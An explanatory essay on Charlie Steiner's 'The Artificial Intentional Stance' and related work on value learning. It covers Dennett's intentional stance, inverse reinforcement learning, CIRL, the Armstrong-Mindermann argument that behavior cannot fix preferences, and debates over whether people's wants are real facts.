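# Charlie Steiner's "The Artificial Intentional Stance" and inferring goals from behavior

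## Why behavior does not settle what someone wants

In July 2019 Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about value learning, posted a short essay called "The Artificial Intentional Stance" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for research and debate on AI safety. Value learning is the project of getting an AI to learn what humans want so that it can act on it. Steiner asked how such an AI could get from raw sensory data to the idea that there are people who want things.

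Observing more of people's behavior is not enough for a machine to determine what they want. Desires don't appear in a camera feed, or even in a complete list of where the atoms are, so the obvious approach is to infer them from what people do, and researchers have studied that inference closely.

### Dennett's three stances

Steiner took the phrase "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the flow of energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware, reads the program and works out what it will output if nothing breaks. From the intentional stance,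 the player ignores the program too, works out the best move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has about the board, and expects the computer to make that move.

Predictions that are easier to make rest on extra assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine malfunctions, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. But by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to follow step by step, so an opponent could use only the intentional stance.

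Dennett justifies the intentional stance on the grounds that it works. Dennett writes that the choice of stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong", and the same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a physical object when repairing it. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that the only way to confirm that a belief exists is to check how well the strategy predicts behavior.

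Somebody using the strategy still has to decide which desires to ascribe. Dennett's rule is to choose the ones the creature ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and to assume perfect rationality until the evidence forces a lower estimate. Dennett acknowledged that this is circular, since desires can be inferred from behavior only given beliefs, and beliefs only given desires. The ascriptions are anchored by the creature's need to survive, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that evolution has designed it well. But people are not perfectly rational, so a machine that must learn their goals cannot rely for long on the assumption that evolution has designed them well.

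### Learning a reward by watching

Machine learning researchers usually represent desires with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it could face. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring from an agent's behavior the reward function it seems to pursue. IRL usually assumes that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so.

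Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using IRL directly for value learning. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently, as though nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a two-player game in which the human knows the reward function and the robot does not. Both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward, so the robot gains only by helping the human.

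Their own example shows how a person's choices can change when a robot is learning from them. A human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does best by making one of each, to teach the robot that the two values are close.

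CIRL drops the assumption that the human acts as if alone, but it requires the human to know the reward exactly and play the game sensibly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named human rationality as one of CIRL's assumptions and showed how to relax it. Steiner objects instead that the game assumes the robot can already pick out the human as its teammate.

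Even if a human is perfectly rational, their behavior does not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal and any behavior fits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the general problem to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, which first set out IRL formally and acknowledged that many rewards fit the same behavior. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out zero, but this rule for breaking ties does not come from the behavior itself.

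### Strawberries and biscuits

The problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational, because then both its reward function and its planner are unknown. The planner is the rule, rational or not, by which the agent turns its reward function into behavior.

Suppose a person offered a strawberry or a biscuit picks the strawberry 9 times in 10. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the noisy (Boltzmann-rational) chooser, which picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably it picks the option with the higher reward. If the strawberry has a reward of 1, the biscuit has a reward of 0, and β = ln 9 (about 2.2), then the strawberry's weight is exp(ln 9) = 9 and the biscuit's is exp(0) = 1. The probability of choosing the strawberry is therefore 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which exactly matches the person's behavior.

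If both signs are reversed, the strawberry has a reward of −1 and the planner is backwards, favoring the food with the lower reward. The strawberry's weight is then exp(−2.2 × −1), which is again about 9. In a third account, both foods have a reward of zero and the pattern comes from a fixed habit.

| Account | Reward for strawberry, biscuit | Planner | Chance of strawberry | What a helper should bring |
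|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes strawberries | 1, 0 | noisy, β = ln 9 | 0.9 | strawberry |
| Hates strawberries | −1, 0 | noisy and backwards, β = −ln 9 | 0.9 | biscuit |
| Does not care | 0, 0 | fixed 90/10 habit | 0.9 | either |

A thousand more offers would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. New foods do not help much either. Suppose the person also chooses strawberries over crackers 3 to 1. The first account then gives crackers a reward of 0.5 and predicts that the person will choose crackers over biscuits 3 to 1. If that prediction comes true, it is evidence against a habit with no pattern, but the account with both signs reversed makes the same prediction, with crackers at −0.5. The habit account can also make this prediction if it uses the same formula and treats the numbers as facts about the habit.

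### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) tests whether preferring the simplest explanation would rule out the second and third accounts, which seem silly. The paper makes the machine's task easier by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

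Without further assumptions, a person's behavior is compatible with any reward. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them by ignoring the reward and always outputting the policy. This matters when a machine has to act on the reward it infers. By an earlier result, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

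They then added a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for the pair is therefore, give or take a few lines, also a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because a few lines of code can build them from the policy. In one, the reward is zero and the planner is pure habit. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward. This person is perfectly rational and wants every typo and every missed train. A third pair is the second with both signs reversed.
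3. Any sensible pair has a twin with both signs reversed, and the twin is about as simple, since it takes little code to flip two signs.
4. The sensible pair is probably much more complex than the minimum. It has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and that takes a great deal of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to state how much of each price was bias.

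Steps 1 to 3 are proved for any reasonable programming language, which excludes one designed to give the sensible pair a one-character name. Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and in one person from day to day, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for the split in centuries of trying. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The argument still works without step 4, because if simplicity cannot reliably separate a person's goals from their exact opposite (step 3), it is not a safe guide for a machine that will act on the answer. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not fix the method either.

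Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether looking inside someone's head would reveal what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but the action is the same. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell which she wanted only by knowing which part represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and brains do not come with those labels.

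They conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must already have some, since they judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong later extended the idea in an essay that treats preferences themselves as a stance.

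### Which ambiguities matter

Most later work on IRL fixes the planner in advance, often as the noisy chooser, and asks how much behavior then reveals about the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give a noisy chooser the same behavior exactly when they differ only by two kinds of adjustment. One moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. The other, potential shaping, pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Neither adjustment changes how policies rank, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because choices depend only on the differences in value between actions, so raising the value of every action equally does not change behavior.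 *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings, including continuous ones, and adds that behavior does not determine the reward for things that never happen.

Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are is fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward. In the strawberry case, a machine that assumed β was 1 would infer a reward of 2.2 instead of 1, and would still bring strawberries. Some noise is even useful, because someone who always picked the strawberry would reveal which food they preferred but not by how much.

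The serious problems start when the machine uses the learned reward somewhere new. Suppose the person discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the learned reward includes a shaping bonus of 900 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. If the person leaves one step after entering, the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, which cancels the bonus. A machine that plans with a factor of 0.91 calculates a penalty of 910, so each brief visit seems to lower the total reward by 10. If the true rewards are around 1, the machine will avoid the kitchen for no good reason. Behavior doesn't limit the size of such bonuses, so even a tiny change in the discount factor can make them outweigh the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove this in general, and prove the same for small changes in how actions lead to outcomes. They also find that a slightly wrong assumption about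 the person's own discounting can badly distort what the machine infers.

That last finding is awkward, because the standard models assume a constant discount factor and much psychological research suggests that people do not have one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) observes that earlier formal results on what IRL can recover all assumed a constant discount factor. People also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of a person who is still learning how to act well. They prove that guarantees on the inference are possible in some cases and impossible in others.

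More varied data fixes part of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if a machine watches someone in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the reward it learns will carry over to new environments, even if the machine never fully identifies that reward.

But observing someone in varied environments can't rule out that they hate strawberries and plan backwards, since that account fits their behavior in every environment. The later results exclude it by assuming that β is positive. This is surely right for ordinary people, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense and does not come from the data.

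*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts this and proposes that machines first learn from behavior on tasks where the reward is known. Earlier researchers had estimated people's skill at a driving task in this way, using the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. If drivers steer around the obstacles, they are not trying to minimize reward. But someone has to tell the machine that obstacles are bad, and assume that drivers plan in much the same way on tasks where the reward is unknown.

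## Steiner's argument that an AI must learn the human way of describing people

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record that somebody has already divided into a person, their actions and their options, such as a list of choices between strawberries and biscuits. A camera feed does not come divided this way. Steiner considers how a machine could make the division itself, and concludes that it would have to learn from humans how they do it.

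GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the essay under 27 July 2019. The listing shows 12 points and no comments, though the count would miss any deleted ones. Steiner had already used the phrase "artificial intentional stance" in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), which GreaterWrong dates to 8 July. There it meant a family of strategies for learning about, predicting and dealing with people, along with a language for the rest of the world. Steiner warned against taking it to mean a single model of people, especially one in which they are perfectly rational.

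### Why the strawberry needs a human description too

Suppose someone wants to eat a strawberry, and a programmer wants an AI to learn this. In the obvious design, the programmer first trains the AI to predict the world as well as it can, using whatever concepts help. Steiner calls the resulting model the AI's native ontology. The programmer then adds a rule that one object in the model, the person, is an agent with desires.

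This fails because a desire has to be for something. If the AI models the person as an agent but still models the strawberry as a cloud of molecules and eating as a series of chemical reactions, it has no good way to represent what the agent wants. Delivering strawberry pulp to the stomach through a tube involves much of the same chemistry as a meal, but few people who ask for a strawberry would accept that. People think of eating in terms of human desires and abilities, and of a strawberry as something a person can get and eat.

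Steiner connects this to the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what a thing lets a particular creature do. Most people who see a door think of opening or locking it, while an experienced thief may think of ways around it, so the same door affords them different things. Steiner concludes that the AI needs a model of the whole world in terms of what it affords the human, as well as a special model of the human.

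The argument assumes that people's wants involve human-level concepts, which is hard to deny, and that the most predictive model may not use them. Even if both are true, an AI might succeed by translating the human concepts into its own. A commenter on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* wrote that an AI would be doing exactly what it should if it found a good way to express someone's values in lower-level terms.

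Steiner replied with the example of health. Someone who wants to stay healthy does not specify what each organ should be doing. With today's medicine, an AI that aimed at health and an AI that aimed at preserving a certain arrangement of organs might act alike. Better technology could lead them to act differently, because a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, and the second AI would prevent it. This is a good reason to distrust a translation the AI has learned only from present-day cases, but it does not rule out one based on a full understanding of the human concept, a possibility Steiner took up in October.

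### Picking out the human

Steiner next discusses CIRL, a game in which a machine helps a human whose reward it does not know. The machine's designer decides in advance how it will model its human partner, and the machine then treats whatever produces its observations as that partner.

But the entire universe produces the observations. A recording of someone choosing a strawberry depends on their appetite, on the shop that put strawberries by the entrance, and on the camera. A machine can model only part of this, and nothing in the game guarantees that the part will match what we would call the person. It could fit its model of an agent to the shopper and the shop together, and then help a "teammate" whose goals include selling strawberries.

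Steiner had run into this problem five months earlier. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 26 February 2019) described a failed attempt to give an AI the skill of reference, which is the ability to get from a word or an example to what a speaker means. An earlier post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, had compared this to looking for what a person is pointing at instead of looking at the finger. The AI would learn to predict the world, learn from a few labeled examples which courses of events were good, and then try to bring such events about. But many concepts fit a few examples about equally well, and most of them are not the one the human meant.

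Steiner therefore considered training the AI on a game in which it sees some objects and has to identify the category that a human would find obvious. An ancient Roman could learn from a few gestures and some broken Latin that a foreigner was talking about horses, because the Roman already has the concept, even though horses are physically complicated. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler, but explaining it to the Roman would take a long lesson. Like the Roman, an AI that was good at the game would find human concepts easy to pick up and alien ones hard.

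The category that best fits a set of human examples of strawberries is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes any plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool them. A very capable AI could find this category and score perfectly without learning what a strawberry is.

CIRL seemed to offer a solution. If the AI assumes that its examples come from a teammate who is trying to point at something, and the teammate shows it real strawberries but no plastic ones, it can infer that plastic ones do not count. But this works only if the AI takes the human to be its teammate. If it takes the teammate to be the whole process that generates the examples, it may learn the category of things that people think are strawberries, which includes plastic ones. Telling the AI which part of the world is the human is itself an act of reference, so CIRL requires the skill that Steiner wanted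 it to teach. Steiner concluded that an AI could not learn to refer first and learn about people later.

Engineers can avoid this problem in simple settings. The robot in the paperclip game cannot mistake its partner, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the human into the rules. Steiner is concerned about a machine that can model more than a human-sized piece of the world, and so might find something that fits the role of partner better than the intended person does. This possibility casts doubt on whether a powerful machine in the real world would be playing the CIRL game with us, but it does not affect the mathematics of CIRL.

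### Getting from the model to a plan

An AI could have an excellent model of people and still not help them. Steiner therefore also requires that the rest of the AI be able to find "what the humans want" in the model and use it to make plans. If the designers know where and in what format the model stores this information, they can read it out directly. Otherwise they must extract it indirectly, for example by asking questions or giving examples.

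Neither route is easy. A trained model does not come with labels, and neither does Alice's brain in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example. Questions and examples refer to things, so they work only if the AI already interprets them roughly as a human would.

In February, Steiner considered several things an AI could do with a human concept of goodness once it has found one. The AI could make decisions as a human would, but people have plenty of complaints about human decisions. It could also treat goodness as a kind of stuff and make as much of it as possible, or as a process to follow. For the last two options, someone still has to translate the human concept into the terms in which the AI predicts and plans. Steiner admitted to having made more progress on how to understand humans than on how to turn that understanding into highly optimized plans.

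### Why training for prediction is not enough

It is also unclear how an AI could learn such a model. Engineers often train a model by scoring its predictions and adjusting it until they improve. But the native ontology is by definition the model that predicts best, and Steiner wants the AI to have a different one. In the comments on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner wrote that human values appear only in a narrow zone, "more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics". Training an AI only on prediction would push it toward a lower level of abstraction, where it can use more detail to improve its predictions. People disagree about whether the more detailed model would still contain the human description.

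Steiner doubts that limiting the AI's resources would solve this. The case for limiting them is that people cannot keep track of atoms, and they may talk about beliefs and desires because this lets them predict one another with little effort. An AI that had to predict well with similarly limited resources might end up with the same description. But the psychological models that people use have changed over history, so efficiency allows at least that much variation, and an AI trained for it could settle on an inhuman model of humans. Steiner concludes that the model will need information from humans, about humans.

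The historical evidence only weakly supports this conclusion. Steiner gives no examples, and the fact that concepts changed does not show that the old and new ones were equally efficient. Maps have also changed, largely because later ones are more accurate. If psychological concepts changed for the same reason, people may have been approaching a single best answer. People may also have changed their theories of why others want things, such as the theory of the four humors, while ascribing wants in much the same way. Better evidence would be two ways of describing people that predict about equally well, take about the same effort to use, and disagree about what somebody wants.

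Armstrong and Mindermann's proof provides something close to this. The same person can be described as a strawberry lover or as a strawberry hater who plans backwards, and the two descriptions are equally accurate and about equally simple. The proof applies only to descriptions that split a person into a planner and a reward. But if efficiency cannot settle even whether someone likes or hates strawberries, it does not pick out a unique description, and Steiner does not need the historical claim to show this.

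How efficient a description is also depends on who is predicting and for what purpose. Hallgren (2026), in *Taxonomy of Agents*, treats descriptions such as "has a memory" or "can reason about other minds" as forms of compression. People choose such compressions for their predictive power in specific contexts. An AI with far more memory than a person, and different things to predict, could reasonably choose others.

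These points support part of Steiner's conclusion, that prediction and efficiency alone do not pick out the human description, but they are less helpful for working out what information would. A record of human behavior is already information from humans about humans, and it leaves the strawberry question open. The AI needs evidence of how people interpret behavior, or built-in assumptions that serve the same purpose. Steiner expects this to be complicated, because the stories people tell about one another are complicated. The model also needs enough detail to include what matters to the person, but not so much that it no longer describes them in terms of beliefs and desires.

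### Environments that nobody has lived in

Suppose an AI has a good model of someone in human terms. Steiner leaves open whether that person should trust the AI to design an entirely new environment that, according to the model, they would find extremely pleasant.

A model that works well in everyday situations may fail in unfamiliar ones. In the thread on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner gave the example of a system that has learned to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. It may do this perfectly and still fail on 33, which takes six binary digits, because no number in its training took more than five. To succeed, it probably needs a design that lets it represent numbers flexibly, and perhaps knowledge from some other task. With values, even the right answer is unclear. Steiner observed that people who agree on all the everyday cases can disagree widely about visions of utopia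 or trolley problems, which are thought experiments about whom to save.

A similar question, this time about predicting AI systems, came up in 2021 in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why a system that had behaved like an agent with a certain goal in every observed situation should keep doing so in a very different one. The post's author replied that you can require a model to hold in new situations too, but that to build one you would want to mirror the real causes of the behavior as closely as possible.

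If that is right, it is a problem for Steiner's proposal. An AI that models the causes of human behavior more closely will tend to go into biological detail, which Steiner says leads away from beliefs and desires. The best description of what people want may not be the best one for predicting how they would react to a world unlike any they have known. An AI that designs new environments would need both descriptions and a way of keeping them consistent.

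### Why values do not come as a separate part

Steiner returned to the connection with planning in *The AI is the model* (2019). Steiner had originally hoped to extract a person's preferences as a simple object, something like a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. An engineer could then plug this object into an AI that would separately work out how to get good outcomes.

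The post starts from the same point as the July essay, but its example is a gym instead of a strawberry. Steiner's desire to go to the gym is not a desire for any particular arrangement of atoms. The AI needs human-level versions of "Charlie", "go" and "gym". Steiner compares this to the biologist Jakob Johann von Uexküll's idea of an umwelt, the world as a given animal models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which the tick recognizes by a certain smell and body temperature. To help a person, an AI needs a model of that person's umwelt.

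Steiner grants that an AI with a complete understanding of humans might be able to convert all this into a utility function in its own terms. The function would have to cover whole courses of events (world-histories), because human concepts often involve duration and change. A snapshot of someone wearing a marathon medal does not show whether they ran the race. But there are far too many histories to list. Even a toy world with ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and over ten moments it has 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰.

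A short rule such as "count the paperclips" can assign values to any number of histories, but nobody has a short rule for what people want, least of all in terms of atoms. Any usable version would have to be compressed using human-level concepts, and Steiner argues that this compressed version is more or less the entire AI.

Steiner gives two reasons why values and planning then fail to separate cleanly. First, the planner cannot work from a finished utility function alone. It has to keep using the human-level model to check, for example, whether a new plan would still count as going to the gym. Second, if engineers train the whole system together, each part adapts to the others.

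Frequent consultation shows that the values part would be large and constantly in use, but engineers could still choose to keep it separate. A chess program may consult its scoring rule millions of times during a search, and programmers can still write the rule and the search as separate pieces of code.

Steiner's other, stronger reason is that people have views about how an AI should treat their values, and an AI that listens to them may need to change how it interprets what it has learned, or even its decision rule. If these views count as preferences about the AI's own code, then the supposedly simple preferences contain a specification of the whole AI, and there is no fixed planner left to plug them into. Steiner advises giving up the search for a separate "human values" object, except in special cases that nobody should count on.

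GreaterWrong lists this post under 4 October 2019 with 14 points and one comment. The commenter largely agreed with Steiner and wanted to encourage more posts like this one, but noticed that the first nine votes had produced a total score of only 5, so at least one must have been negative. The commenter guessed that readers might have disliked talk of intentionality because it sounded like Continental philosophy, doubted that it mattered for AI, disagreed with an approach that breaks down neat abstractions, or disliked how Steiner had written the post.

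## Is there a fact about what a person wants?

In the July essay, Steiner mostly assumes that whether something has goals depends on how you choose to model it. If there were a plain fact about what each person wants, an AI could look for that fact without learning anyone's way of describing people. Steiner defended the assumption in a separate essay, which compares people to thermostats.

### The thermostat and the Doritos

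The thermostat has one temperature sensor, one dial, and one wire that turns the furnace on when the sensor reads below the dial setting. A generous observer might say that it wants the whole house at that temperature. But if someone blocks the upstairs vents, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and it now acts as if it wants only the downstairs to be warm.

You can repair the description to cover both situations, and repair it again after the next surprise. Each repair makes it more accurate, but also brings it closer to an account of the device's parts. Eventually the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, and you may as well use physics. Steiner does not think any of these descriptions is the true account of what the thermostat wants. Someone who knows all the physical facts and still asks what it really wants has mistaken a feature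 of our models for a feature of the object.

Steiner thinks the right description of what a person wants also depends on the environment. In the environment where humans evolved, Steiner would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, Steiner eats those instead, and the description has to become "wants things that taste good". If heroin were pumped into Steiner's brain, Steiner would act like someone who wants more heroin, and predicting that takes anatomy and chemistry. The first description worked in its original environment but failed when the environment changed too much. Steiner concludes that no single level of idealization reveals a person's true values, so a programmer cannot just tell a computer to assume that humans are agents and infer their values.

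Heroin is the weakest of these examples. Blocking the vents changes only the thermostat's surroundings, while heroin changes the brain, so someone who believes in real desires can say that the drug created a new one. They can also say that the Doritos eater wanted tasty food all along, and that fruit used to be the tastiest food around. That description covers both environments and is still about desires. But many people who eat Doritos would say that they want to eat better. To decide what they want, you have to weigh what they do against what they say, and the physical facts don't determine how much weight to give each.

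### Replies from readers

The essay's main critic argued that it undermines itself, because anyone who builds an AI wants something from it. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for an AI to assume that people have wants must also mean something by "bad", and that meaning probably comes down to what people want.

Steiner replied that people do want things in the ordinary sense, meaning that models that include wants are useful for predicting people. But Steiner said they do not "Really Want" things, because that would require one privileged way of getting from a person's physical state to what that person wants. The ordinary sense is enough for Steiner to call something bad.

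Steiner borrowed an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander about train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that run together and then diverge. A passenger who has only traveled the shared stretch has never had to choose a line. When the lines split, asking which one the passenger really wanted all along doesn't help. The passenger will end up on one of them, but "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" is no use to someone who is still deciding.

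The critic also argued that a model rich enough to predict that people build models of people must treat at least some of them as agents. Someone who models people as elaborate thermostats, for example, would not expect them to write books about control theory. Steiner pointed out that a simulation of every atom would reproduce the books without any reference to desires. The critic agreed, given enough computing power, but said that no human could predict the invention of physics that way, though an AI might be able to.

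Steiner then suggested, only as a possibility, a less extreme alternative to simulating atoms. A psychological model could split the role of "wants" among several parts that reinforce or oppose one another depending on the situation. It could predict everything people say about wanting without any part that represents a want. If such a model worked well, it would show that one can account for the evidence without describing people as agents.

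The critic responded that you can predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will beat a randomly chosen player without being able to predict his moves. To predict the win by modeling the parts of Kasparov's mind, you would have to be as good at chess as he is. Ascribing a goal to someone can therefore take far less computation than that person uses to pursue it.

This is an advantage, but it doesn't establish what people want. The rules of chess define winning, so everyone already knows what Kasparov is trying to do, but few other parts of life have such rules. Even in chess, a Kasparov who wanted to lose but always chose moves that worked against his own goal would win just as often.

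In the end the critic agreed that nobody can read a "platonic Want" directly off a person's physical state, at least without much more work in psychology and philosophy, which might include defining a fair bargain among the person's conflicting wants. The critic still thought some of Steiner's difficulties were manageable. If wants change over time, the AI can go by what the person wants now. If people use several models of themselves, some are better than others, and researchers could study how the brain weighs them. The critic was more concerned that every such model works only in a limited range of situations.

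Another reader objected that the comparison with a thermostat ignores people's ability to introspect on their desires, and that a good model of those desires would also have to model the introspection. Steiner mostly agreed, but noted that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function. Introspection also has no separate organ, so dividing the mind into parts that introspect and parts that don't is another modeling choice. Introspection gives an AI evidence about people that no thermostat could provide, but the AI still has to interpret that evidence, since what people say about their desires often conflicts with what they do.

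In a later discussion, a commenter made the more basic objection that Steiner's arguments might show only that outsiders cannot work out what someone wants from their behavior. There could still be a fact about what the person wants, and evidence from evolution or the brain might reveal it. Steiner answered that you can infer what people want from evolution only if you already know what evolved creatures tend to want, so you have to start with some interpretation. The commenter is right that a fact can exist even if nobody can infer it, but someone who believes in such a fact should be able to say what it consists of.

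### Desires as roles in the brain

June Ku has tried to do this in detail with MetaEthical.AI, a program written for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, compresses its behavior well, and charitably interprets the person as mostly rational. A physical state counts as a desire if it plays the role of a desire in that algorithm. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a state's role is what makes it a mental state. In a discussion of a 2021 talk about the project, Ku said that desires are real on this view because some physical states do play the right role.

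Steiner asked what the right role is, because it seems to depend on things outside the head. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. You can't tell whether such a thermostat is trying to warm or cool the room until you know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a new superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it met had a device feeding pleasure straight into the brain. If it instead first met humans in the environment where they evolved, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though their brains would be much the same.

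Ku replied that what a mind's beliefs and desires are about depends on how it reasons. If a brain's workings make the most sense when we assume it is thinking about whatever causes certain sensations, then its beliefs and desires are about that cause, not just the sensations.

Steiner then asked what it means for one explanation to make more sense than another. Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the future. It could predict which button a person will press better than any psychologist, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Steiner therefore asked for whom Ku's explanation is better. If someone built such a demon, Steiner would want to tell it to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

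Ku's criteria are a partial answer, because the length of an explanation does not depend on whether the demon needs it. But simplicity alone cannot rule out the account with both signs reversed. Ku needs charity for that, and charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Anyone who accepts Ku's criteria can say that there is a fact about what a person wants, but the demon would have to be told to use them.

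### What Dennett's Martians miss

Dennett discussed a similar demon in 1981, using an example suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick. It involves Martians so intelligent that people would seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. The Martians could predict the Dow Jones average days in advance by tracking Wall Street particle by particle. If they never needed to ascribe beliefs to people, perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

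Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker and countless other people could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what these cases have in common has missed a real pattern.

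Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They overhear Mrs. Gardner on the phone to someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows at an intersection and avoids a collision, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

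So although nobody has to take the intentional stance, how well it would work is an objective fact, even for an observer with no use for it. Dennett also points out that the insides of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its states to heat. But suppose engineers let it see people shivering, hear people say they are cold, and know enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. They also let it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. As its connections to the world multiply, its insides could do fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations fit. Dennett thinks that for human beings, the chance that two radically different interpretations are equally good is negligible in practice.

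This is a strong reply to Steiner's thermostat argument. A thermostat that checks the weather stripping might well notice the blocked vents too, and get someone to clear them. Testing it in more environments would then support the claim that it wants the house to be warm. So even if more testing makes the description of a simple device less agent-like, it need not do so for a complicated one.

But Dennett's interpretations assume that people are rational. Without that assumption, the evidence fits a strawberry hater who plans backwards as well as it fits a strawberry lover, however many connections to the world the person has. Dennett also concedes that when someone holds contradictory beliefs or deceives themselves, even in mild and familiar ways, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and desire. Two interpretations of a person may also be about equally good, and one real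 pattern does not rule out another.

An AI trying to help people will often meet such cases, so Dennett's realism does not solve Steiner's practical problem. Even if the demon could see every pattern in a person's behavior, it would still need to know which one to act on.

### Why one reading feels like a fact

If several readings are possible, it is odd that we rarely notice them. Armstrong offered an explanation in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (6 August 2019), which replies to a commenter called Veedrac, not to Steiner. Veedrac accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed signs, but thought that simplicity might still distinguish two physical people, one who competently pursues good outcomes and one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly backwards competence.

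Armstrong answered that a statement about someone's preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. People take Dennett's intentional stance to predict behavior. They take what Armstrong calls the preference stance to find out what someone wants, so that they can satisfy those wants. An interpretation can be good for predicting behavior but bad for finding out what someone wants.

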